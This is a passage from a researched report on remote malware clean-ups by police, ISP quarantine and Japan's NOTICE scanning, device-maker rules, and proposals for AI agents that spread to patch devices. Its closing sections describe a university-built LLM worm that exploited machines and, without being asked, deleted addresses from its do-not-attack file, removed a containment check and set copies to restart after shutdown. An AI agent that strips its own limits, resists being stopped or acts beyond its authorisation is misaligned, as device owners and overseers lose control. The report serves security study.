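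Police used a version of this method against Emotet, a program that spread through spam and delivered other criminals' ransomware. Infected computers tried to contact the servers on a built-in list about every fifteen minutes. In January 2021, a foreign police force working with the FBI replaced a file on one of Emotet's servers with its own, which infected computers then downloaded as a routine update. According to FBI agent Blair Newman's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), the file gave each computer new encryption keys and replaced the criminals' list of servers with a list of police servers. The police servers recorded the computers' addresses so that someone could notify the owners.

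The method reaches only computers that are switched on and connect to download the police file. Police had identified about 1.6 million computers worldwide that appeared to be infected, including more than 45,000 in the United States. After 24 days, about 2,000 of the American computers, or roughly 4%, had downloaded the file.

### From a lawsuit to Rule 41

The first American operation of this kind targeted Coreflood, malware that recorded keystrokes to steal bank details and had infected more than two million Windows computers over nearly a decade. In April 2011 the government filed a civil suit against 13 unnamed operators and seized five of their servers and 29 domain names. It also obtained a restraining order that let it respond to infected computers in the United States with a command to stop running the malware, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action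 to Disable International Botnet*. Owners the government identified could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood.

The command lasted only until the computer restarted, and then the server had to send it again, as eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently* explained. Even so, the American part of the botnet soon shrank by nearly 90%. The Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* (2011) gave two reasons. Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus programs caught up with it, and internet providers helped the FBI warn victims, who cleaned thousands of machines themselves. One victim was a hospital network with about 2,000 infected computers. Because the malware had stopped, the hospital staff could investigate and repair the damage without having to stop further data theft.

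The FBI then began uninstalling Coreflood, but only for owners who had agreed in writing. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that the FBI sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to the computers of 24 victims, none of whom reported any harm. The average was nearly 800 commands per victim, so most of the victims must have been organisations.

Before December 2016, a judge could generally issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district, which made it hard to get a warrant covering a botnet with victims across the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*, the Supreme Court sent Congress a change to Rule 41 of the criminal procedure rules in April 2016. The change took effect that December. One judge can now authorise a remote search of many computers, but the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* require that the computers "have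 been damaged without authorization and are located in five or more districts".

Malware counts as damage because it impairs a machine's integrity, so this provision covers infected routers but not ones that are merely vulnerable. An American judge therefore could not use it to let the FBI patch uninfected machines, which are the ones a patching worm is supposed to protect.

The rule also covers searches and seizures and does not mention repair, so agents treat deleting malware as a seizure. In the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, written in December 2023 for a case about hacked routers, an agent argued that the hackers had turned the routers into instruments of crime, which the government may seize. The FBI would seize them by deleting the malware, without collecting the routers from people's homes.

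In France, prosecutors have approved clean-ups as part of criminal investigations. Japan's active cyber defence law, passed in May 2025, is mainly about prevention. It allows the police, and the armed forces in the gravest cases, to enter and disable computers being used in a serious attack, normally with an independent commission's prior approval. A hacked router taking part in such an attack might qualify, but an idle vulnerable one would not.

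### Cleaning computers in other countries

Retadup was a malicious worm that mostly used its victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup* recounts how the antivirus company found a flaw in the worm's communication with its servers, most of which were in France, and proposed a way to use the flaw to the French Gendarmerie. With a prosecutor's approval, the Gendarmerie replaced the main server in July 2019. The new server removed more than 850,000 infections, according to Tripwire's *Joint effort neutralized over 850k infections of Retadup worm*, making this by far the largest clean-up described here. SecurityWeek reported that the vast majority of the computers were in Latin America, with Peru first and Venezuela second. The French operation therefore changed hundreds of thousands of computers in countries where French prosecutors have no authority.

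The French security company Sekoia was more careful about acting on computers in other countries when it dealt with PlugX, a spying program that also spread through USB drives. Sekoia had access to a server that infected computers still contacted, and it could have sent them a removal command. Instead, it gave its data to police and response teams in the affected countries and, SecurityWeek reported, left the decision to them. French judicial authorities began a clean-up in July 2024, and Sekoia offered the same method to other countries through Europol, the EU's police agency. Officials could use an online portal to choose which of their country's networks to clean. The Hacker News (2024) reported that ten countries had a legal framework for taking part. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports a total of 59,475 removal programs sent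 to 5,539 internet addresses. That is nearly eleven per address, presumably because computers shared addresses or contacted the server more than once.

The FBI ran the American part of the operation under nine successive warrants, from August 2024 to January 2025. According to the Justice Department, the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks and asked internet providers to tell the owners. Courthouse News reported that the command made PlugX delete the files it had created, stop running and then delete itself. Asking each country first probably reduced the number of computers cleaned, since Sekoia had spoken of several million victims worldwide.

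### Email servers and home routers

The FBI has also accessed infected machines directly. In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state exploited flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, to install web shells, small scripts that let them control a server through the web. Microsoft published patches in March, and many owners cleaned their servers. At the end of the month, hundreds of American servers still had one group's shells. In a warrant application that prosecutors asked the court to unseal (Lowery and McIntyre, 2021, *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents*), the FBI argued that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the shells. Each shell had its own file name and location, which made it hard to find, and some owners lacked the skill to remove it.

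The agents had the passwords for the shells. They logged in to each one, copied it as evidence, and used the shell itself to run a command that deleted it. The government asked the court for permission to wait up to 30 days before telling the owners, but the Justice Department (2021) announced the operation on 13 April, days after it began. The FBI emailed owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to pass the message on to the others.

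The December 2023 affidavit concerned the KV botnet, which a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon used to disguise where its attacks came from. The botnet consisted mostly of Cisco and NetGear routers that their makers no longer supported. The FBI planned to send KV's own commands, first to get the addresses of other infected routers and then to delete the malware. It would also change settings to keep the hackers from regaining access right away. The agent asked to wait up to 60 days before notifying owners, again through their internet providers and a public notice.

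In January 2024 the FBI acted against a router botnet built on Moobot malware, which Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was using for espionage. The Justice Department (2024) put its size at hundreds of routers, while the FBI's director, quoted by The World (2024), said "well over 1,000". According to the Justice Department, agents copied and deleted the stolen data and malicious files, and changed the firewall to block remote management. For a time they also collected routing information, but not the content of messages, to catch the GRU trying to return. Like Hajime's blocked ports, the firewall change could also lock out a legitimate technician, but it was reversible, and owners had an agency they could ask about it.

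### Operations in 2026

Operation Masquerade, which the Justice Department announced on 7 April 2026, came closest to what a patching worm does. The GRU had broken into TP-Link routers and changed which servers they used to look up internet names, so that some users trying to check their email reached a fake login page. The FBI sent compromised routers in more than 23 states commands that collected evidence, restored the normal settings and closed the route the hackers had used to get in. According to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*, the FBI entered the routers by the same method as the GRU. iTnews reported that there were thousands of routers, but the official announcement gave no count.

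Two other operations cleaned websites that criminals had used to infect visitors. In June, police from the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and Germany acted against SocGholish, a criminal group's malware. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks botnets, reported that 14,971 infected sites had been cleaned. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) described the removal of similar malware from over 100 servers in November. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and had contributed to ransomware attacks that cost 44 American victims about $28.8 million. Shadowserver worked with internet providers and response teams to notify the owners of infected computers and help them clean up.

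Authorities often act against botnets without changing private machines. In March, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against the control servers and operators of four botnets of connected devices, including Aisuru, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets*. An operation announced on 1 September cut off computers infected with Sality from their operator but left owners, internet providers and response teams to clean them, according to the department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

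### What stays broken

Remote clean-ups usually remove one piece of malware and leave the conditions that let it in.

| Operation | What the authority changed | What it left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | The malware's keys and server list | Ransomware and password stealers that Emotet had already installed | Newman |
| Exchange, 2021 | One hacking group's web shells | The flaws in Exchange and any other malware | Justice Department |
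| KV, 2023–24 | The malware and some router settings | Unsupported software and any other malware | FBI |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | The malware on computers that called in | Infected USB drives and computers kept offline | SecurityWeek |
| Masquerade, 2026 | Router settings and the GRU's way in | Old routers that need updating or replacing | Justice Department |

Some repairs are also easy to lose. Restarting a KV router cleared the malware but also undid the FBI's protective changes, leaving the router open to attack again. A restart removed Hajime's protection too. A factory reset reverses the Masquerade changes, which lets owners overrule the FBI, but an owner who resets a slow router for an unrelated reason may undo the repair without knowing it.

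None of these operations is known to have damaged a machine, but the evidence is thin. Coreflood is the only case in which the FBI reported what owners told it afterwards, and those 24 owners had agreed to the removal beforehand. In the other cases, the evidence comes from the FBI's own tests. A household whose router failed the day after a clean-up would have had little reason to suspect the FBI, since notice of the operation might arrive weeks later or never.

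### How a clean-up compares with a patching worm

Unlike Welchia, a government clean-up can often affect only infected machines. A command written in KV's language does nothing to a router that isn't running KV, so a wrong address on the FBI's list would have been harmless. Masquerade is probably an exception. If agents got in the same way the hackers did, an uncompromised TP-Link router with the same flaw could presumably have accepted the commands, so the FBI would have had to rely on its list being right.

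A remote clean-up is also easier to test than a worm. The FBI tested its commands for the KV botnet on every Cisco and NetGear model it had found there. For Snake, a Russian spying program, FBI agents first examined some infected computers with their owners' permission. Welchia's author could hardly have tested a patch on the Navy's network or an airline's check-in computers. The FBI's warrants also expired after 14 days unless a judge renewed them. An owner who objected could find out which agency had acted and which court had approved it.

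But clean-ups are slow and reach few machines. The FBI deleted the Exchange shells more than five weeks after Microsoft published the patches, and Sekoia found the PlugX server ten months before the French operation began. Malicious worms can infect most of their targets in minutes. Police also act only after a break-in, and only if they consider the malware important enough. The household with the faulty login page would get no help until someone had hacked its router, and might not get any even then.

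Hackers tried and failed to stop a 2024 FBI operation against a Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*.

### Privacy and consent

Critics objected to the change in Rule 41 before it took effect. In testimony published by U.S. Courts, one witness called remote searches by police invasive and potentially damaging, and complained that the amendment would expand their use without regulating them. The witness was mainly concerned with surveillance software on a suspect's computer, which the other half of the amendment covers. Deleting a web shell is much less intrusive than reading someone's files, but the worry about regulation applies to both.

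The FBI answers part of this objection in its applications by promising not to collect the content of communications and to make no changes beyond the listed steps. The KV affidavit states that the FBI would not install software on the routers. It also cites a 1978 Supreme Court decision allowing police to search an innocent person's property if they have good reason to expect evidence of a crime there. The argument for delaying notice is that warning thousands of owners would also warn the hackers, who could change the malware before agents reached it.

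Owners have less say than they did in 2011, when the FBI obtained written consent before uninstalling Coreflood. In 2021 the FBI deleted web shells from Exchange servers without informing or asking the owners, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*. Some people had thought even the Coreflood plan was too invasive. Gunter Ollmann, a botnet researcher quoted in Dark Reading's *Feds Ready To Take Next Step Of Uninstalling Coreflood Malware*, expected the debate to continue but thought that forcing the removal would do more good. He may well be right about harmful programs that no owner wants, and the FBI's restraint so far supports his view.

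But most of that restraint is voluntary. The amended rule requires officers to make reasonable efforts to notify owners, but it doesn't require them to test their commands or make their changes reversible. The committee that drafted it expected investigators to install software on large numbers of victims' computers under a single warrant, which is more than the FBI asked for in the KV case. Investigators could request such a warrant in the future, and the judge would normally hear only the government's side before deciding.

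## How can neglected devices be protected without breaking into them?

Government clean-ups start only after a break-in and reach few machines. Weaver and Ellis argue that patch management can do everything a benevolent worm could do, faster and with much less risk. They are right about networks that have an administrator, but owners of neglected home routers often ignore warnings. Action by the internet provider works much better than warnings, but providers have little reason to pay for it.

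### How updates normally arrive

On a company network, each computer runs a small program that sends a central server a list of the installed software. When a patch comes out, the administrator tries it on a few machines and then tells the server which groups to update. Each computer downloads the patch, checks the maker's digital signature, installs it and reports whether it worked. If something breaks, the administrator halts the rollout and the remaining machines keep the old version. Weaver and Ellis concede that this takes extra software, site-wide rules and a place to test patches, but say a well-run company needs these anyway.

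With automatic updates, the maker keeps the device up to date instead of an administrator, and the household only has to agree once. A router might contact its maker's server once a night, download any newer version of its software, check the signature and restart. Many devices keep the previous version in a second part of their storage and go back to it if the new one fails to start.

Fast patching has its own risks. In autumn 2026, a spate of outages affected Microsoft services, banks and US air traffic control. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributes them to organisations rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI-assisted attackers. These organisations at least had staff who could withdraw a bad update.

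Neither method helps when a router has no automatic updates and its owner will never install a patch by hand. They also don't help when the maker has stopped writing patches, as had happened with most of the routers in the KV botnet.

### Cutting off infected customers

An internet provider can tell whose infected camera is on its network, but an outsider cannot. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, traced the addresses from which Mirai was scanning between January 2016 and April 2018, and found over 87% of them in consumer broadband networks. They then worked with a European provider that had several million customers to test what a provider could do.

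The provider received a daily list of infected addresses from the Shadowserver Foundation. When a customer's address appeared on it, the provider left the infected device alone and moved the connection into a "walled garden", a quarantine that allowed access to only 41 internet domains, including webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Trying to visit any other site led to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Customers could restore their own connection by filling in a form about what they had done, but lost this option if the provider quarantined them repeatedly within a month.

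From November 2017 the researchers assigned 123 newly infected customers at random to three groups and monitored them for 14 days.

| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, with an email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing for 14 days | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

About 3 of the 40 quarantined customers remained infected, compared with about 11 of the 43 who were not notified. The groups were small, but a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Email made no measurable difference. Of the interviewed customers who were sent only an email, just half remembered receiving it.

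Surprisingly, three quarters of the infections disappeared without any warning to the customers. Mirai does not survive a restart, which explains part of this. But when the researchers restarted seven vulnerable devices in their laboratory and put them back online, Mirai reinfected six of them, in an average of 2 to 47 minutes depending on the device. The customers' devices stayed clean for at least three weeks, so something else must have changed, but the researchers could not determine what. Vigilantes who release a protective worm and then see infections fall may therefore be taking credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway.

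The researchers followed 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, and found only five infected again over the next five months. Hajime, by contrast, typically protected a device for a few hours. This part of the study had no comparison group, so quarantine may not be the only reason so few were infected again.

Customers rarely updated their devices' software, which a patching worm would have done for them. Of the 60 interviewees who remembered reading the notice, 22 had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password and 23 had reset something, but only one mentioned updating a device's software. About a third of the quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. Most of them still got rid of Mirai, perhaps because unplugging a suspicious device works even if the customer misunderstands the problem.

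The main obstacle is cost, which the provider bears while the benefit goes mostly to whichever website the botnet would have attacked. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, 22 of 137 said they could not work, and six threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider never quarantined its business customers or customers of its cheaper brand, and after 14 days only 58% of the infected business customers were clean. Some customers also need more than one quarantine. An earlier study by Çetin, Altena and colleagues covered 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers.

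A patching worm is meant to reach machines before anyone infects them, and quarantine can do this too. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) describes a trial with customers whose servers could have been used by attackers to amplify floods of traffic. In the quarantined group, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who only got an email and over half of those who were not notified. The last figure is high largely because many of these servers were online only briefly. The researchers concluded that quarantine could not be a solution for the whole internet.

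### Japan's search for weak devices

Japan's national NOTICE programme finds vulnerable devices and warns their owners. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a government research body, began the searches in February 2019. According to *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years* (Eto and Kasama, 2025), NICT scans the addresses of participating providers, identifies devices that require a password, and tries about 600 easily guessed user name and password combinations. If one works, NICT tells the provider, which warns the customer.

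Trying passwords on a stranger's camera comes close to breaking in. It would be an offence in Britain, and Japan had to change its law in 2018 to let NICT do it. The permission was due to lapse after five years, but parliament removed the time limit in 2023. Technology Decisions' *Japan to test for vulnerable IoT devices* reported criticism of the effect on privacy, to which NICT replied that its testers would not intrude on any device. The difference is slight, since a test succeeds only by logging in, but NICT doesn't change anything on the device or use it to reach another.

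NICT sent providers 61,845 notices in the year to March 2024. The number of devices it could enter through Telnet or a similar login service fell from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 three years later, a drop of 32%. The warnings may not account for the whole drop, because owners replace old equipment anyway. But new weak devices were also appearing, which hid some of the repairs.

The largest improvements came when one company could fix many devices at once. *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況* (Eto, 2025), a presentation to a Japanese government committee, gives several examples. In March 2022 NICT found more than 4,000 identical devices with a guessable password on one provider's network. The provider had supplied these routers itself, and it had updated them all by early May. In 2024 a provider that serves apartment buildings used its own network to block outside access to a vulnerable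 model of wall-mounted router, without entering any of the devices. The number visible fell from 13,939 in May to 1,295 in June.

Owners are much harder to reach. Takashima (2026), in *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか*, reports on a test in which participants received a NOTICE warning by email in a room furnished like a home. Only 5% picked it out as catching their attention. Nearly half of the others had noticed it, but 89% of those took it for spam or thought it didn't concern them. Providers told NICT that people do not expect their own equipment to be vulnerable and cannot act on a warning unless they know which device it is about.

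Eto found that the number of vulnerable devices usually falls after a round of warnings and then levels off. He compares the remaining devices to snow that stays on the ground all winter.

NOTICE also warns owners of infected devices, but as of mid-2025 it covered only Mirai infections. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) shows that Mirai's share of the Japanese devices seen scanning for Telnet had dropped to around 30% by the end of March 2026. NICT found that other malware had overtaken Mirai on such devices worldwide during 2025. Owners of devices with one of the newer infections might therefore get no warning.

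### Putting the duty on makers

Japan's experience also suggests that rules for manufacturers help. Since 2019 its technical standards have required new routers and cameras to accept software updates, and either to come with a unique password or to prompt the owner to change the default one. Takashima reports that fewer than 10% of the weak-password devices NICT finds went on sale after the standards took effect. Older devices have had more time to fall into neglect, so the standards don't fully explain that low share. The standards also have gaps. By January 2025, NICT had found weak passwords on 57 models released since 2020, 45 of them certified as meeting the standards. Some let the owner postpone changing the password, and others accepted a weak new one.

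British law has similar rules. Since April 2024, regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have banned universal default passwords on consumer connected products. Makers must also give people a way to report vulnerabilities and state how long they will provide security updates. The password ban would have blocked the main way that Mirai, Wifatch and Hajime got into devices. But the rules do not set a minimum support period, and they do not protect the cameras people already own.

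The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, but most of it is not yet in force. From 11 December 2027, makers will have to design products securely and deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Automatic security updates will have to be on by default where suitable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that products sold before that date are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* adds that the technical standards makers are meant to use to assess many products are not ready.

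The Act's reporting rules already cover old devices. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting it. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* says that this applies to products already on the market and to those whose support has ended, and that makers must also inform affected users. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue. But the maker of an unsupported router has to warn users without having to write a patch, and if it sold the router through a shop, it probably doesn't know who owns it.

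### Would good practice be enough?

On 24 November 2026, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. They wrote that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" the agency had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attackers mostly used default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weaknesses in the interfaces through which programs exchange data. A patching worm would have done little against most of these attacks because no patch was missing.

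This supports the critics, but the NCSC was writing about organisations, which have someone who can follow its advice. Its first recommendation is to keep a thorough inventory of equipment and check what is reachable from outside, which few households will do. AI also leaves less time to protect neglected machines. In one attack that CyberScoop describes, an AI agent with very little instruction took 90 minutes to find and exploit a flaw at an Argentine healthcare organisation.

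### How many devices are left?

Nobody seems to have a reliable worldwide count of unsupported devices, but Japan has some of the best figures for neglected ones. In April 2025, NICT found 14,667 devices with guessable passwords and 4,119 with serious software flaws across 125 million addresses, or about one device for every 6,700 addresses. The true number must be higher, because NICT tries only about 600 passwords and looks only for flaws on its own list. The count probably also misses many unsupported devices. Providers told NICT that they cannot send a warning when they have no remedy to offer, and NICT plans to extend its surveys to devices that have lost support.

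Even a few hacked devices can do a lot of damage. The GRU needed only a small botnet of routers for spying. Criminals also route their traffic through hacked household devices to hide where it comes from. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) links such attacks to about 3 billion yen of online banking fraud in 2024.

But a patching worm would not help many of the devices that other methods miss. If the maker has stopped writing patches, the worm has nothing to install. It could block ports, as Hajime did until the device restarted, or destroy the device, as BrickerBot did. An internet provider can often block the same ports from its own network, as the provider serving apartment buildings did, and reverse the change if a customer complains.

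A worm therefore has an advantage only where a patch or a safer setting exists, the owner ignores every warning and the internet provider does nothing. Such devices certainly exist, because providers have little reason to spend money on them. The British and EU rules put duties on makers, importers and sellers, but not on internet providers unless they also supply the router. Yet the provider is usually the only company that knows whose device it is.

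## Would AI agents that spread to fix flaws change the case?

A patching worm has nothing to install on a device whose maker has stopped writing patches. AI agents might remove that limit, because a language model can write a repair for software that no human expert has time to study, but it can also write an exploit. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that much of the cost of developing an exploit is the same however many people use the software, so attackers have concentrated on popular products. If agents can develop exploits cheaply, products with few users, such as an obscure brand of camera, become worth attacking too.

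Criminals are already trying to use AI agents to break into computers. In the summer of 2026, a Symantec honeypot posing as an unprotected AI service received the full instructions for a malicious agent. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026), the agent was told to scan for targets, break in, steal passwords and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. A benevolent agent would have different aims but need many of the same capabilities.

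### How an antibotty network would work

Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) make the clearest proposal for a benevolent version in *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet*. They compare the internet to a body without an immune system and propose an "antibotty" network, in which every device would act as an antibody, checking its neighbours for malware and acting on what it found.

In their example, a friend visits a home and the friend's phone joins the wifi, where it can reach every device, including ones that nobody updates. Suppose the household's laptop finds that an old camera is infected or open to attack. The laptop could cut the camera off from the network, or it could exploit the camera's flaw before a botnet does and use that access to install a patch. While the camera waits for a patch, nearby devices could filter its traffic or route it through a safer machine. If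 no patch exists, all the neighbouring devices could refuse to connect to the camera, which the researchers describe as killing it. The devices would announce what they were doing and coordinate using methods that criminals developed for running botnets.

The proposal does not consistently distinguish devices that already carry malware from those that are only vulnerable, although the law and the quarantine analogy treat them differently. It also leaves open what a patched camera does next. If every device takes part, the camera would presumably start checking and patching its neighbours, making the system a patching worm. If only devices whose owners had installed the software did the checking, the system would be closer to a security program that breaks into other people's machines.

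### Would the neighbours get there first?

Madhavapeddy and colleagues say that an antibotty network would outrace global botnets because each device has far fewer addresses to scan. A home network typically has 254 usable addresses, and the internet's 32-bit address space has about 17 million times as many. But a botnet divides the work among its devices. At Mirai's peak size of 600,000 devices, a botnet scanning 200 addresses a second from each device could cover the whole space in about 36 seconds. A laptop scanning its home network at the same rate would finish in 1.3 seconds, which is about 28 times faster, not 17 million.

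The laptop's lead helps only with flaws it already knows about. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a language used by a large share of the world's websites, prepared to release patches for two critical flaws. According to thezvi's *The Hackening* (2026), Amazon reported that attackers had been exploiting one of them as early as 17 October, four days before the planned release. A network of neighbours that acted on official warnings would have started after the attackers, however quickly it could scan.

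Neighbours can also reach devices that a global botnet cannot scan directly, such as most home cameras, which sit behind a router that blocks outside connections. The proposal addresses the danger that a visiting phone with malware on it could reach these cameras. But many of them would never have shared a network with an infected phone, and a faulty repair could break a camera that was in no danger.

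Constant checking also adds network traffic. If each of *n* devices checks all the others, every round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, the same number as the status reports in the Xerox worms. That is 380 messages for a home with 20 devices and nearly a million for an office with 1,000. An office would probably have a few machines check all the others, which is roughly what ordinary security scanners do now.

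### Pacemakers, light bulbs and alerts

Madhavapeddy and colleagues call their proposal a thought experiment because a single device cannot easily tell whether its neighbour is a pacemaker or a light bulb, so it may cut off something a person's life depends on. They suggest a hierarchy of controllers to coordinate groups of devices, with extra protection around critical ones, much as the body keeps most antibodies out of the brain. They do not say who would run the controllers. Attackers might also try to turn the defence against the network, for example by making a healthy device look infected.

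Alerts between devices could also help attackers, because an alert has to describe an attack well enough for other devices to recognise it. An attacker who joined the network could learn new methods this way. Vigilante's alerts have this weakness because they contain the attack itself. Madhavapeddy and colleagues suggest encrypting alerts so that only trusted devices can read them, or varying the software between devices so that an attack on one fails on another.

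Encryption may protect less than it would have in 2025. Before the PHP patches came out, one of the researchers who had found the flaws told Dan Lorenc, whose company distributes software packages, that something was coming in PHP. That night, Lorenc's team found one of the flaws using a leading AI model and little more than a request to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP. If knowing which product has a flaw is nearly enough to find it, an attacker may learn a good deal from seeing which devices the network has begun to patch.

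The researchers also postpone the question of how things on the internet should expire. An antibotty network would need an answer early, because Welchia ended in large part due to its expiry date.

### The call to inoculate old devices

In April 2026 Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, decided that the thought experiment had become urgent. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that wrote a working attack on a web browser by linking four vulnerabilities. He wrote in *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat* that hundreds of millions of devices could not easily be upgraded and would run vulnerable software more or less forever. The only practical short-term defence he saw was for the strongest models to generate "beneficial attacks" that would inoculate older devices by remote exploit. Local defences would be notified of a vulnerability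 and apply the exploit to nearby devices within seconds.

He points out that current models can work directly on compiled software, so they don't need the source code of a random router or pacemaker to try to inoculate it. The pacemaker is a surprising example, since the 2025 paper used one to show the need for care. But his observation weakens the earlier objection, because an agent that can read a device's software, file names and settings could often work out beforehand what the device is. It would still not learn who depends on the device at the time, or whether its owner has left it unpatched on purpose.

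Opinion has shifted since the idea first appeared. In *Presenting our Ecology of the Internet ideas at Aarhus 2025* (2025), Madhavapeddy wrote that he was nervous about presenting it that August and that his audience treated it as science fiction. *Rewilding the Web* (2026), his report on a workshop in Edinburgh in May 2026, says that nobody doubted antibotty networks could work. People asked instead about safety, fair access and how much computing knowledge someone would need to guide the networks. The speakers included economists, lawyers, ecologists and a novelist, so the shift reflects growing familiarity with AI agents more than the judgment of security engineers.

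### Five days to reach half a network

Nobody seems to have released a benevolent AI worm. The best evidence of how one might behave comes from a hostile worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built at the University of Toronto and describe in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They tested it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, workstations and connected devices, and they planted at least one weakness in each machine.

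An ordinary worm carries one or a few fixed exploits. The Toronto worm carried instructions and tools for a language model, which worked out an attack for each machine. The worm looked for machines it could reach, chose one, examined what was running on it, guessed at its weakness, and tried to get in and gain administrator control. If that worked, it installed a copy of itself, which went on to the next machine. The model was a 2025 open-weight model, which anyone can download, and it could run on a single graphics processor. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each time.

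| Stage | Machines per run, out of 33 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 82% of attempts |
| Gained administrator control | 23.1 | 44% of attempts |
| Installed and started a copy | 20.4 | 88% of machines it controlled |

The worm got into more machines than you would expect from the 44% because other copies tried again when one failed. It also used flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Given published information about three such flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

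The Toronto worm was very slow by the standards of earlier worms. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The malicious worm in Weaver and Ellis's simulation infected 30 machines in four minutes, so a patching worm as slow as the Toronto one would protect almost no machines in time. The main runs may even overstate the worm's performance, because a shared pool of processors ran its model. In a separate test, it set up the model on a captured machine in about two thirds of 32 attempts.

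Better models and hardware will shorten those five days, and probably have already. The National Law Review's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Target Company Websites* (2026) describes a real campaign that year in which a criminal directed AI agents at 1,200 websites. The agents broke into more than 100, taking 23 hours on average. More importantly, an agent only has to work out an exploit once for each model of device. A small, fast program could then use it on every identical camera, which is closer to what Madhavapeddy has in mind. AI therefore helps a defender most before release, by cutting the time it takes to prepare an exploit and a patch. Attackers save the same time, though, and they can skip most of the testing.

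Someone also has to pay for the computing power an AI agent uses to reason. In the Toronto design, copies on small devices sent their questions to copies on captured machines with graphics processors, and the researchers stress that this costs the attacker nothing extra. A benevolent worm that did the same would increase strangers' electricity bills. Bontchev's objection about wasted resources lost much of its force as computers became more powerful, but it applies fully to a program that needs a graphics processor to run.

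In two thirds of the failed break-ins, the worm chose a suitable method but carried it out with faulty commands or code. These mistakes did no harm because nobody depended on the virtual machines, but they might on a hospital's server. The machines also had no security software, and every one was vulnerable. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, said in Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) that AI's ability to spread was real and growing, but he distinguished a controlled test on deliberately vulnerable targets from working conditions.

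### Limits that the worm deleted

Without being asked to, the worm in Guan and colleagues' experiments tampered with its safeguards and set up copies to restart. The researchers gave it a file of addresses that it must not attack, and at various points the worm found the file and removed the address it was planning to target. Another check was supposed to keep copies from starting outside the laboratory, but by mistake it also blocked them on some machines inside. Several times the worm found this check in the copy's code, deleted it and tried again. In two runs it also set up copies to restart after someone had stopped them.

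The worm never escaped, because the barrier was on the computers hosting the virtual machines, which the worm could not access. The researchers concluded that whatever contains an agent must sit somewhere the agent cannot change. A benevolent worm can't meet that requirement, because it would have administrator control of strangers' machines and every limit it carried would be a file on one of them. Welchia could not edit its own expiry date, but an agent able to rewrite its code could remove such a limit. It could also remove a permission check like the one planned for Aitel's nematodes, which would have asked a server before each attack.

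If every copy of an agent had to consult a model on its author's server, the author could stop them all by switching off the server, unless a copy found another model to use, as criminals' agents already do. This would be a better way to stop them than Welchia's author had. Guan and colleagues deliberately avoided this dependence to show that an attacker doesn't need it. A central server would also be a valuable target, because anyone who took it over would control every machine the agents had entered.

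Without a brake like that, stopping the worm means finding every copy. In one run, the Toronto researchers accidentally packed the network's management passwords into the worm's files. The worm found them, shared them among its copies and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop all the copies by hand but missed one, even though the network had only 33 machines and they had built it themselves. That copy still had the passwords and started a second wave. John Walker had warned that one surviving copy of ANIMAL would be enough to start it spreading again.

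### Agents that left their test

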